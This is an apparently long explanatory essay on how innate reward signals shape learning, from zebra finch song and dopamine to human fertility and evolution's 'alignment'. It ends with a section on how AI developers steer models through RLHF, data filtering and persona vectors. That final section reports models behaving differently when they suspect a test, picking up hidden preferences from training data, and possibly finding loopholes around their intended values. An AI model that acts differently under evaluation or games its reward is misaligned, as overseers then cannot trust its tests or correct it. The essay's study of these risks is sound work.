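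The memorising period may end less sharply than the timetable suggests. In *A memory-driven auditory program ensures selective and precise vocal imitation*, zebra finches tutored only after day 45 scored 51.7 for similarity to their tutor's song, compared with 65.2 for birds that had a tutor throughout or met the same one again. The late group had heard less song in total, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of age.

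Memorising a song depends on having a live tutor as well as being the right age. Young zebra finches copy a live adult but copy poorly from a loudspeaker. *Fluorescent Biosensors for Neurotransmission and Neuromodulation*, a review, describes an experiment that may explain why. A live tutor's song triggered dopamine release in a song area of the young bird's brain, but a recording of the same tutor did not. When researchers used light to stimulate this dopamine input during playback, the birds learned from the loudspeaker. The inborn rule seems to be roughly "store what a live adult sings near you at this age", and the content of the song comes entirely from the adult.

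The father's song may also become attractive in itself. In *Song preferences predict the quality of vocal learning in zebra finches*, Rodríguez-Saltos, Bhise and colleagues (2023) let young males press keys to hear either their father or a familiar neighbour. Early in song learning, the young birds preferred their father.

### How the bird scores its own practice

Finches aren't fed for singing well, so, as *Correctness is its own reward* points out, the learner has to construct its own reward signal by comparing what it hears with the song it is aiming for. The first direct evidence of such a signal came from adult birds. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues made 26 zebra finches hear apparent errors in their own singing by playing a 50-millisecond snippet of song-like sound over about 44% of their renditions of a chosen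 syllable.

The researchers recorded 125 neurons in the midbrain area that sends dopamine to the song circuit, and 17 of them responded to the errors. On average, these neurons fired 75% less just after a distorted syllable and 77% more when a possible distortion did not come. In another experiment, the speaker distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. Singing the first syllable without distortion raised firing by 67%. The increase was only 22% for the second, where the bird had less reason to expect distortion.

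The distorting sound might simply have been unpleasant, so Gadagkar and colleagues also played recordings of distorted and undistorted song to birds that were not singing. The neurons' responses to the two kinds of song did not differ. The sound counted as an error only when it replaced the one the bird was producing.

Two papers published in *Nature* in March 2025 tested whether young birds use this signal to learn. In the first, *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine and song in six young males from day 61 to day 100. Using 124 acoustic features, they measured how far each rendition of 25 syllables was from the bird's adult version, and compared that distance with the average for the previous 11 renditions. For 24 of the 25 syllables, dopamine rose after the renditions that had improved most on recent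 ones, and for all 25 it fell after those that had slipped back most.

The signal therefore behaves like the reward prediction error δ, with the bird's recent average in place of the learned value:

signal = quality of this rendition − average quality of recent renditions

Suppose we score a syllable out of 100 for how closely it matches the father's song. A beginner who averages 20 and sings a 30 gets a signal of +10. A nearly adult bird that averages 95 and sings a 90 gets −5, even though he sang the syllable far better. Because the signal compares a bird with his own recent average, it can guide him from the start, whereas a signal that measured only the distance from the father's song would be low for nearly everything a beginner sang.

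Dopamine also predicted how the song would change. Kasdin and colleagues identified which acoustic changes accompanied high dopamine in a block of 150 renditions, and over the next 600 the song moved, on average, in that direction. However, they defined quality by the song each bird ended up with, so the same result would arise if dopamine pushed the song towards something other than the father's version. A supplementary analysis provides some evidence against this, since dopamine was higher after renditions that contained a newly acquired element of the tutor's syllable. The study did not alter dopamine, and Kasdin and colleagues say that proving causation would require doing so.

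The other paper, by Qi, Richard Mooney and colleagues at Duke, provides part of that evidence. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice* (2025) reports that when the researchers blocked dopamine signalling in the song circuit, the birds kept singing but almost stopped improving. Blocking acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, had a similar effect, but only dopamine tracked how good a rendition was.

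Qi's thesis describes how the group measured improvement by training a neural network to estimate a bird's age from the sound of a syllable. The estimate normally rose by about a day for each day of practice. In one experiment, the researchers used a drug to silence the part of the basal ganglia devoted to song in five birds for a day. The birds sang about as much as before, but their estimated age barely rose.

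Dopamine also rose whenever a young bird sang, and rose further when the rendition was good. This may help explain why he practises so much without outside reward, though it does not show that singing feels good. Dopamine may also affect effort. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* concludes from work on Bengalese finches that dopamine conveys errors and also influences how hard the bird sings and how it chooses a correction.

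*Nature* has since corrected both papers. In the Columbia study, a conversion error had clipped the sound in 15.9% of the data, according to the author correction. The team repeated every analysis with the original audio and kept its conclusions, though some exact figures may have changed. The Duke study had matched some syllable lengths and volumes to the wrong dopamine recordings, according to Briefly's *Author Correction*.

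Once the song has crystallised, the bird no longer needs the same corrections. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (Xiao and Roberts, 2026, preprint) reports that brief bursts of dopamine move from later parts of the song to its beginning as it matures. When the researchers suppressed the signal at the start of the song, adult songs gradually deteriorated, so even a finished song needs continuing upkeep. A male practising alone gets sharp error signals, but according to Asterisk, the same circuits suppress them when he sings to a female.

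### How strongly inborn bias pulls a song back

Young birds copy the songs they hear, but song also has inborn features. Makoto Araki and colleagues reported in 2016 that zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches learned their foster parents' syllables but sang them with the silent gaps typical of zebra finches. Some neurons in the young birds' auditory cortex responded to those gaps and fired selectively for zebra finch song.

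In 2005, Timothy Gardner and his colleagues tested how far learning could override such a bias. Normal canary song consists of phrases in which the bird repeats one syllable many times. Even canaries raised without hearing any song develop phrases. The researchers played young canaries synthetic songs that lacked phrases. The birds imitated them very accurately, so the inborn bias hardly limited their early learning, but as they matured they rearranged what they had learned into phrases.

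Olga Fehér and her colleagues looked for a bias that works across generations. A zebra finch that grows up without hearing an adult male sings an abnormal song. Their 2009 study used such birds as tutors. The pupils copied their tutors but changed some features of the song, and the pupils' own pupils changed it further in the same direction. After three or four generations, the songs were close to those of wild-type birds. This happened both in a colony and in chambers that held only a tutor and a pupil, so it did not require a group of birds to select the better songs.

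A simple model shows how strong the bias must have been. Let b be the share of the remaining difference from normal song that each generation removes:

difference after n generations = starting difference × (1 − b)^n

If b is 0.1, a pupil's song is 90% as abnormal as his tutor's, and 66% of the original abnormality remains after four generations. If b is 0.5, 6% remains. The recovery Fehér and colleagues observed suggests a substantial b, though real birds may not remove the same share in each generation. Even a small b that is hard to detect in one pupil can determine what a population sings in the long run.

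Neither experiment shows whether the bias lies in what the bird remembers, in how it evaluates its practice, or in which sounds its vocal organ produces easily. The bias still allows a lot of variation, since healthy zebra finches sing different songs from one another.

### What opens and closes sensitive periods in the cortex

In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel ran the classic experiments on sensitive periods in mammals. They closed one eye of young kittens for some weeks. After they reopened it, most cells in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye, and the kittens could barely see with the reopened one. Closing an adult cat's eye had little effect.

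Later work on mice showed that the sensitive period opens when inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, become strong enough. Takao Hensch and his colleagues studied mice lacking one of the enzymes that make GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter. Closing an eye did not shift the responses of these mice's visual cortex unless they were given diazepam, a sedative that strengthens the effect of GABA. In normal young mice, diazepam opened the period early. One explanation is that inhibition suppresses the cortex's spontaneous activity, so signals from the eyes have more influence on which connections survive.

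The timing also depends on experience. Animals raised in darkness enter the sensitive period late, so the cortex does not finish organising itself before there is anything to see.

The sensitive period closes when the brain adds restraints on rewiring. One is a mesh of molecules that forms around many inhibitory neurons. In 2002, Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved this mesh with an enzyme in adult rats, and closing one eye then shifted the responses of the visual cortex, as it does in young rats. Another restraint is Lynx1, a protein that weakens the effect of acetylcholine. Mice without it keep their juvenile flexibility into adulthood. Adult brains evidently retain much of their capacity to rewire.

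When the visual cortex is stable, the brain areas that learn to interpret its signals do not have to relearn them. This stability is a disadvantage for animals whose early experience was unusual. If a baby has a dense cataract in one eye and surgeons remove it late, the child may have lasting poor vision in that eye, even though the eye itself then works. The cortex adapted appropriately to the input it received, but that input was a poor guide to what the child would see later.

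### A sensitive period for learning from company

Animals can also have a sensitive period for learning from a reward. In 2019 Romain Nardou, Gül Dölen and colleagues gave mice a day with their cage mates on one kind of bedding and a day alone on another, then let them choose between the two. Adolescent mice came to prefer the bedding they had shared. This preference peaked at around six weeks of age and was absent in fully mature adults.

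After one dose of MDMA, adult mice tested two days later again learned to prefer the social bedding, and they could still do so at least two weeks after the dose, long after the drug had left the body. The effect required oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens, and mice that received MDMA while alone did not regain the preference. In 2023 the group reported that psilocybin, LSD, ketamine and ibogaine also reopened the sensitive period, for a few days to about four weeks, while cocaine did not.

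The bedding test alone cannot show whether an adult learns less from company or enjoys it less. The researchers favour the first explanation because oxytocin's ability to alter connections in the nucleus accumbens declined with age and returned after MDMA. The implications for people are unclear, since human adults form new friendships without drugs and a preference for bedding is a very small part of social life.

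### Puberty as a scheduled change of reward

Puberty changes some rewards. Chen and Macosko list it among the triggers that alter the strengths of competing inborn drives. They compare this to changing the value of a variable in a program, and contrast it with the gradual adjustments by which the cortex learns. In reinforcement learning terms, the reward r changes for some events, while the learning rule can stay the same.

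Margaret Bell and Cheryl Sisk reported in 2013 that adult male hamsters with no sexual experience learned to prefer a place where they had encountered the scent of a female's secretions, but juvenile males did not. Juveniles given testosterone did learn the preference, unless they also received a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. The young males could already smell the scent, but the hormone made it rewarding, so the genome did not have to specify any particular female or how to find one.

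The same thing presumably happens to concepts people learned as children. A boy who thought kissing was disgusting at nine can find a classmate attractive at fourteen, though he has known her for years and learned little new about her. The lever became attractive to the salt-deprived rats in much the same way.

The schedule depends on the body's condition as well as on age. People who cannot make leptin, a hormone whose level rises with stored fat, usually do not go through puberty without treatment. This makes sense if stored fat once indicated whether a body could support a pregnancy. Better nutrition has helped make puberty earlier. The average age of first menstruation in parts of Europe fell from around 16 or 17 in the nineteenth century to about 13 in the late twentieth, although the early records are patchy. The rewards that begin at puberty therefore arrive while many teenagers still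 have years of schooling ahead of them.

Laboratory evidence is mixed for the popular theory that teenagers take risks because puberty makes rewards more exciting before self-control has matured. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Ivy Defoe and colleagues found that adolescents took more risks than adults but about as many as children. Teenagers may have more serious accidents than children partly because they have access to cars and alcohol. The evidence that puberty changes sexual rewards is much stronger than the evidence that it makes teenagers seek danger in general.

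### Childhood as protected exploration

Human children depend on adults for an exceptionally long time. In foraging societies, they generally eat more food than they produce until their late teens. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that this period exists partly for exploration. Any learner has to divide its time between trying new things and using what already works. A child whom adults feed and protect loses less by trying new things, so it makes sense to explore first and use the results later. Gopnik compares childhood to simulated annealing, a search method in which a computer starts with large random changes and gradually makes smaller ones. A young finch's song similarly varies a lot at first and then becomes more consistent.

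Some experiments support Gopnik. In one, she and Emily Liquin let children and adults approach or avoid blocks that could win or lose them stars. Adults tended to avoid anything resembling a block that had lost them stars, so they never found out that their guess about the rule was wrong. Children kept trying, lost more stars and were more likely to discover the rule. In another, four- and five-year-olds were better than adults at working out that it took two objects together to switch on a machine. Adults seemed to assume that single objects switched it on.

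Children might explore more only because they find it harder to plan, remember losses or stick to one strategy. They would still learn from exploring, but that would not show that natural selection favoured a long childhood for the learning it allows.

The length of childhood has other possible explanations. Nicholas Blurton Jones and Frank Marlowe tested the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, and found that young people who had missed years of practice while at boarding school did about as well at several foraging tasks as those who had stayed in the bush. This counts against the idea that people need nearly twenty years just to master those skills. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues found that the brain's energy demand peaks around age five, when it uses more than 40% of the body's total, and that the body grows most slowly when this demand is highest. Childhood may therefore be long partly because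 a child cannot fuel a large brain and fast growth at once. Selection could still have favoured exploration during those years, even if that is not why childhood became long.

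## How much control evolution kept over human behaviour

A genome cannot revise a child's drives after birth, so evolution's control over behaviour depends on how well those drives suit the world the child grows up in. In many respects they still suit it. Nearly everyone eats, avoids injury and seeks out company and sex. The rare people born unable to feel pain walk on broken bones and often die young, which shows how much one inborn signal contributes. Most people still become parents. In 2016, 86% of American women aged 40 to 44 had had a child, according to the Pew Research Center.

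The desire for status is about as widespread. Buss and Durkee (2020) note that high status has been associated with desirable mates, strong allies and plentiful food throughout history and across cultures, which would explain why selection favoured a drive for it. But the link between status and fitness was fairly loose. A meta-analysis they cite of 33 non-industrial societies found a correlation of only 0.19 between men's status and their reproductive success.

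Even so, an essay in Discover calls the theory that brains maximise fitness "obviously, crashingly, stunningly wrong", because people use contraception, adopt unrelated children and take vows of celibacy. Drives can explain both sets of facts. They push people towards food, sex and company, which serves fitness only while getting those things leads to surviving children. That connection can break because the world changes and a cue no longer predicts fitness, because the learner finds a way to get the reward without the outcome that the reward evolved to encourage, or because the learner alters its own drives.

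### Cues that no longer track fitness

Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their spring migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. Climate change has shifted when the plants grow, but the caribou still migrate by day length. This mismatch arose without the caribou learning anything wrong or finding a loophole.

Human appetite has a similar problem with modern food. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health published a trial in which 20 adults lived on a hospital ward for four weeks, eating ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for the other two, in random order. The meals offered on each diet matched in calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, and they lost 0.9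 kg on the unprocessed diet.

The participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant, so taste alone does not explain the difference. They ate the ultra-processed diet faster, and its solid food had more calories per gram. Signals of fullness that evolved with slower, bulkier meals may arrive too late. A two-week trial cannot show how long the extra eating would continue, but it shows that appetite can exceed people's needs by a fifth or more when the food changes.

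A cue can also mislead when someone exaggerates it. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands. An oystercatcher tried to sit on a giant model egg instead of its own. If larger eggs were healthier within the natural range, preferring the bigger egg worked well enough, and selection could not set an upper limit because no giant eggs existed. Sweets and pornography may exploit human preferences in the same way, though nobody has measured the natural range of human cues as carefully as Tinbergen measured a gull's.

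### Rewards without the outcome

Contraception lets people have sex without having children, but it doesn't weaken their desire for sex. Econlib (2010) quotes the journalist Robert Wright's explanation that selection made people love sex, and then love the babies that arrived nine months later, rather than giving them an overwhelming conscious desire for children. That was enough for reproduction until reliable contraception became available.

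The effect on births is very large. A population with low child mortality needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. The United Nations' 2024 estimates put the world average at about 2.25, with more than half of all countries below replacement. The average was about 1.6 in the United States and 1.0 in China. South Korea recorded 0.75 in 2024. At that rate, each generation is little more than a third the size of the one before.

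Contraceptives only partly explain low fertility. French couples began having smaller families in the late eighteenth century, long before reliable contraception existed, so people must also have wanted fewer children. The economist Robin Hanson suggests, according to Econlib, that energetic young people instead pursue status by trying to "save the world", and that children get in the way. If so, fertility is low both because contraceptives let people satisfy their sex drive without having children and because the drive for status no longer leads to children as it once did.

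Small families might still increase fitness if their children, being better educated, had more children of their own. Anna Goodman and colleagues tested this by studying about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929 and tracing their descendants to 2009. People in smaller families did better at school and earned more, and the advantage lasted for generations, but they left fewer descendants. Today's small families therefore look like a real failure of evolution's control, as measured by fitness.

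Artificial sweeteners give the taste of sugar without its energy. In 2007 Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues let rats choose between water sweetened with saccharin and an intravenous dose of cocaine, and 94% preferred the saccharin.

Drugs like cocaine go further, because they raise dopamine directly, without any detector having responded to food, water or company. In 2004 David Redish proposed a change to the learning rule to describe this, in which D is the extra dopamine that the drug itself causes:

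δ = max(r + γ V(next state) − V(state) + D, D)

In the ice-cream example, δ shrank to 0 once the child fully expected the treat. With a drug, δ never falls below D, so the value keeps rising with each dose. If D is 2 and the value rises by half of δ each time, every dose adds at least 1. This would explain why an addict can come to value the drug above everything else.

Redish's rule also predicts that an animal will always learn about a new cue that accompanies the drug, because each dose produces a positive prediction error. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 with rats that had already learned one signal for cocaine. When the researchers added a second signal, the rats learned little about it, just as they would have with food. So the brain can apparently learn to expect a drug, at least in part.

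Most people who try a drug do not become addicted to it. In an American survey from the early 1990s, about 32% of people who had ever used tobacco had been dependent on it at some point, compared with 23% for heroin, 17% for cocaine and 15% for alcohol. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, gives his own lack of interest in cocaine as an example of the gap between reward and desire. But he thinks whole cultures, given time and technology, tend to drift towards things that act on inborn drives more directly, such as video games, social media and fentanyl.

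### Changing the drive itself

Hungry people have always been able to resist food, but until recently they could do little to reduce their hunger without eating. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, mimics GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. The drug acts on neurons in the hindbrain and hypothalamus. In rodents, a closely related drug indirectly inhibits the AgRP neurons that drive hunger.

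Semaglutide reduces how much people want to eat while leaving them able to eat. In a trial published in 2021, 1,961 adults with obesity or excess weight took weekly injections of the drug or a placebo for 68 weeks. Those on semaglutide lost 14.9% of their body weight on average, compared with 2.4% for those on the placebo. An earlier, smaller study of the drive to eat found that 30 people with obesity ate 24% less on the drug over a day of unrestricted meals. They also reported fewer cravings and had a weaker preference for fatty food.

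Chen and Macosko point out that hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem carry the receptor for GLP-1, as do the striatum and other parts of the brain that learn. They cite success in treating addiction with drugs that activate this receptor, which would mean the drugs can adjust several drives at once. That evidence is still early. In a nine-week trial with 48 heavy drinkers, semaglutide reduced craving and how much people drank on drinking days, but not how many days they drank.

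Byrnes groups appetite drugs, attention drugs and hormonal birth control as ways people alter a design they dislike. Birth control fits less well than the others, since most users keep their desire for sex and prevent only pregnancy.

Before appetite drugs became common, Soares remarked that people do not want to swap their love of good meals for the pursuit of genetic fitness. Millions of people have since chosen to weaken their appetite with these drugs, so the remark needs qualifying, but they do it for their health or looks rather than for genetic fitness. Even a woman who takes the drugs because a fertility clinic asked her to lose weight wants a child, not copies of her genes.

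Their motives, such as fear of illness and the wish to be attractive, draw on inborn drives as much as appetite does, so one part of the inherited system is overriding another. The override depends on continued treatment. A year after participants in the 2021 trial stopped their injections, they had regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

### How fast selection repairs a failure

Selection can act on a failure only if it costs some people descendants, and only if those people differ genetically from the rest. Weight gained at sixty has little effect on how many children anyone has, so selection hardly touches it. Low fertility affects the number of descendants directly. Animal breeders use a simple equation to predict how quickly a trait will change:

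R = h²S

R, the response, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. S, the selection differential, is the parents' average, counting each parent once per child, minus the average of everyone in their generation. h², the heritability, is the ratio introduced earlier, here counting only genetic differences of the kind parents pass on.

Suppose that ten women have 16 children between them:

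| Children per woman | Number of women | Children born |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |

The average woman has 1.6 children, but the average child's mother has 2.25, because large families contribute more children and childless women contribute none. S is 2.25 − 1.6 = 0.65. In 2015, Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated from DNA that genetic differences accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how many children British and Dutch women had. If h² is 0.1 and the same numbers hold for men, R is 0.065 children per generation. Fertility would then take about eight generations, or 230 years, to climb from 1.6 back to 2.1. If h² were 0.2, it would take about 115 years.

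This is fast for evolution but very slow compared with cultural change. South Korean women had about six children each in 1960 and 0.72 in 2023. That is a fall of more than two and a half children per generation, roughly forty times as fast as the repair. The calculation also assumes that the environment stays the same. A gene that leads to larger families today may have no effect under the technology of 2150, and the repair would then have to start again. Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that population forecasts should nevertheless allow for heritable fertility, which would raise them above the United Nations' projections.

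Genetic data show that selection is still at work in people. In 2023 Iain Mathieson and colleagues reported 43 places in the genome linked to how many children people had or whether they had any, from a sample of about 785,000. In an earlier study of about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, Augustine Kong and colleagues found that people with more of the variants associated with long schooling tended to have fewer children. The average score for those variants fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, even though actual schooling rose enormously over the same period. At that rate, a change of one standard deviation would take a thousand years.

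Selection may have corrected one misfire involving a drug, alcohol. Many East Asians carry a variant of the gene *ADH1B* that quickly turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, a toxic substance that can make drinking unpleasant, and carriers drink less on average. A study of 2,234 Japanese genomes found that this gene had one of the strongest signs of recent selection. Protection against alcoholism is a plausible reason, but the variant may have spread because of some other benefit. Its spread took thousands of years.

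Groups with different customs can grow or shrink much faster than gene frequencies change. The Amish, a religious community in North America that favours large families, numbered about 5,000 in 1900 and about 400,000 in 2024, doubling roughly every twenty years. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that cultures that were bad at reproduction, such as monastic orders, used to limit their own size. He thinks fitness constrains culture less well now that culture changes quickly within a lifetime. A low-fertility way of life can spread to other people's children faster than it dies out.

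Selection could restore birth rates without producing anyone who wanted fitness itself. Readers discussing Cannell's post suggested that later generations might love having children more than people do now, or that men who forget to use condoms might become more common, and selection would favour either trait.

### Whether evolution succeeded

Much of the disagreement about the human case comes from people judging it by different standards. One standard is how humans behaved in the conditions where their drives evolved. Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago, gave them sensible drives and tested them in Africa at that time. He assumes that each person there came close to maximising their own fitness, although nobody had the concept of fitness.

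This assumption is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. In the 1980s, Nicholas Blurton Jones calculated that the four-year gap between births among the !Kung, San foragers of the Kalahari, left mothers with about as many surviving children as possible. His result depends on a trade-off between the number of children and their survival, which later researchers did not find in other !Kung data.

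In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell judges evolution's control over humans by its results so far, and finds that humans outnumber a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000. He argues that the mechanisms steering people towards fitness can fail in many individuals without this mattering, because evolution built several layers of them. He also thinks that some people consciously pursue something like fitness, and mentions the old nobility's concern with bloodlines. If everything else failed, he argues, the genes behind such a wish would spread.

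The main objection from Cannell's readers is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether the population grows or shrinks. Suppose that half of 1,000 animals carry a gene that makes them better competitors but uses up food that everyone needs. Carriers leave an average of 0.99 successors each and the others leave 0.90. The next generation has only 945 animals, yet carriers now make up 52% of it, so the gene has spread while the population shrank. A population can also grow for reasons that give no gene an advantage. Much of the growth that impresses Cannell came from farming and medicine, which kept people's children alive whether or not their parents cared about descendants.

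Cannell replied that humans are not a failure on any reasonable measure, so the choice of measure doesn't matter. Even so, the Uppsala study suggests that human motives now correspond poorly to fitness.

Katja Grace uses an even broader measure in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*. She argues that selection, in the widest sense, favours whatever goes on existing, and that humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading through space. One reader replied that humans unsurprisingly want to survive and gain resources, because both help with almost any goal. If so, success of that sort would be weak evidence about whether a trained system acquires the particular aim its makers intended.

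Soares and Yudkowsky judge evolution's control by what people want. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why evolution gave people any motive except fitness, and notes that nobody had the idea of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. Soares, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), makes the modest claim that people regularly give up fitness for other things they value. Men's behaviour towards sperm banks supports this. *Ethical sperm donation* describes one donor who had 70 known children, and later more than 200, though donating required little of him. Men would pay for such a chance if they wanted fitness, but sperm banks pay them to donate.

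Many people do want children, however. *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the website of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, responds by imagining a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecules, preventing every illness without changing the child's personality. It predicts that most parents would eventually accept the treatment, and concludes that they care about their children and not their genes. Some parents already adopt, which makes the prediction believable. The worry about AI is that a system might care about kindness only in the way people care about fitness, and would eventually find some equivalent of birth control. Byrnes is less sure how to judge the DNA case. Every gene that selection favoured was made of DNA, so we can't tell from the past whether a different molecule would count. He concludes only that Ev would be surprised by modern people, and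 that AI developers should expect surprises too.

The drive for status is the hardest to explain if evolution could install only crude proxies. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre points out that the signs of high standing vary enormously between cultures, yet people reliably learn the local ones and plan for decades to acquire them. People seek status even on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. A man's attraction to signs of youth, by contrast, does not go away when he learns that a woman is infertile. Tyre later called the post badly written and narrowed its conclusion. He wrote that evolution did not align people with fitness, but did get them to pursue at least one abstract thing even as their surroundings changed greatly.

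Some readers thought Tyre had defined the goal to fit the behaviour, since people may call something "status" because humans turned out to seek it. Grooming marks rank in some primates, and one reader said that learning this had not made him want to be groomed. Another noted that long-term planning for prestige is compatible with a collection of loosely related motives, and that nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether people aim at it. Fitness, by contrast, has an exact definition, so failures are easy to count. This objection considerably weakens Tyre's comparison, but not his point that inborn drives can produce flexible pursuit of something no sense organ detects.

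Byrnes accepts that point and explains it by the approval drive described earlier. A boy can want to sit with the popular pupils at lunch and dream of film stardom at dinner without any concept that unites the two, because his steering subsystem responds well to both imagined futures. Byrnes thinks this method works for certain social goals because the idea of another person's happiness overlaps with the idea of one's own. Fitness has no such overlap, so evolution could not have used the same method to make people want it.

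The approval drive may also be less robust than it looks, because until recently only other people could satisfy it. Character.ai, which offers conversations with AI characters, has claimed to handle 20,000 queries a second. Byrnes expects such companions to become far more persuasive once they have expressive faces and voices. If many people came to prefer praise from these companions to the approval of friends and colleagues, the approval drive would lose its connection with social standing, much as the desire for sex lost its connection with having children.

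## What AI developers can set in training, compared with the genome

A genome cannot adjust when a new product, such as an AI companion, starts to satisfy an old drive. An AI developer who finds a comparable fault in a model can change the reward and retrain it, or go back to an earlier copy. Quintin Pope and the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that powers like these give developers far more influence over AI than anyone has over people. They put the chance that AI causes human extinction at about 1%.

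Developers train a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Developers then train it with rewards. In one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. When a computer can check the result, as in programming, the score can come from running tests on the model's code. In each case, an algorithm calculates how to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the score.

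| Means of control | The genome | AI developers | Main weakness for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Fixed before birth and tied to simple cues | Can depend on written instructions, and can change at any time | Loopholes |
| Experience | Influences attention and timing, while the surroundings supply the content | Choose nearly all the training data and its order | Too much data to check by hand |
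| Repeated attempts | One life per individual | Can restart from a saved copy and change one thing | Large runs are expensive, and a model may recognise a test |
| Inspection | Inborn circuits receive a few learned signals | Can record every number inside the model | The numbers are hard to interpret |
| Direct editing | Hormones and bodily needs strengthen or weaken responses | Can change any weight or internal signal | Side effects on other abilities |
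| Correction after release | None within a lifetime | Can update or withdraw a model | Cannot recall copies that others have downloaded |

### Concepts before rewards

A genome has to specify rewards before the brain has learned any concepts, so it relies on cues such as sweetness, and Byrnes needs his predictors to explain how inborn circuits reach anything more abstract. A language model, by contrast, has already learned a great deal from text about honesty, cruelty and what people find helpful by the time the rewards begin. Developers can write "do not deceive the user" and have another model grade each answer against that sentence. Because the words already activate the concept of deception, developers do not need to find where it sits inside the network, which was the difficulty Turner raised for the genome.

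According to a comment under *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, rewards for language models come from written specifications, or from documents such as the "constitution" that describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and another language model interprets the text.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes points out that RLHF approximates the preferences of human adults, not the drives that helped form those preferences. On his theory of laughter, for example, the drive involves hormones and signals in the hypothalamus and bears little resemblance to an adult's sense of humour, so RLHF captures some of the sense of humour but none of the drive. Pope and Belrose emphasise that human drives are simple, but this matters little for RLHF because nobody knows what those drives are.

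This order narrows the gap between what the designer wants and what the reward measures, because a sentence about deception is much closer to the designer's intention than a taste for sugar is to fitness. It does not address the gap between the reward and what the learner comes to want.

Pretraining also gives a model habits before developers apply any reward. According to Byrnes, a child imitates other people because something makes imitation attractive, but a pretrained model simply outputs the text it predicts will come next. He thinks most of a model's behaviour comes from pretraining and that later training only adjusts it. The pretraining text includes patient teachers, honest friends and many villains.

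### Choosing the data and repeating the attempt

A chick's genes could not stop it from seeing Lorenz's boots, but developers can remove a topic from a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training meant to teach them the missing material, and their performance on unrelated subjects barely declined. They could still use dangerous information if it was included in the prompt.

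*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding training documents about AI systems behaving badly made models misbehave more in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved systems cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%.

However, developers cannot always tell what a model will learn from data by reading it. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers that contained no reference to owls. They then trained a copy of the original model on those sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect depended on the two models sharing the same starting point, so it is a hazard mainly for developers who train new models on the output of their own earlier ones.

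Developers can save copies of a model, which lets them run something close to a controlled experiment on a single individual. They can expose the same model to a hundred versions of a situation, and in each one it remembers none of the others. Natural selection can't do this. Pope and Belrose emphasize this advantage, but Byrnes objects that it would not hold for a system that keeps learning as it works.

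Even without such learning, good behaviour in a thousand repeated trials is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use if the model can tell the two apart. In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that a situation looked like a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that suspicion, misbehaviour increased in some cases.

### Reading and editing a model from the inside

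Developers can inspect everything in a model but understand little of it. Byrnes suggests that it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a language model wrote "apple" rather than "banana", while aircraft designers can usually explain why a plane pitches to the left. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* likewise treats access to the weights as a reason for hope, but one undermined by the slow pace of research. Since 2025, though, researchers have begun to train models using what they can read of their internals.

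The clearest example is *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic. They had a model answer questions in an evil manner and then in an ordinary one, and recorded its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it produces text. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

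Adding a multiple of the vector v to the model's activations while it writes makes its answers more evil, and subtracting it makes them less so. The same method also produced vectors for sycophancy and for inventing facts.

The researchers then trained models on flawed answers, which normally moves a model along v. Adding v during training prevented much of this shift. Suppose the flawed answers would push the activations 4 units along v. If the researchers add those 4 units themselves, the model already produces answers like the ones in the data, so training has little left to change. When they stop adding v, the model's character returns to roughly where it began.

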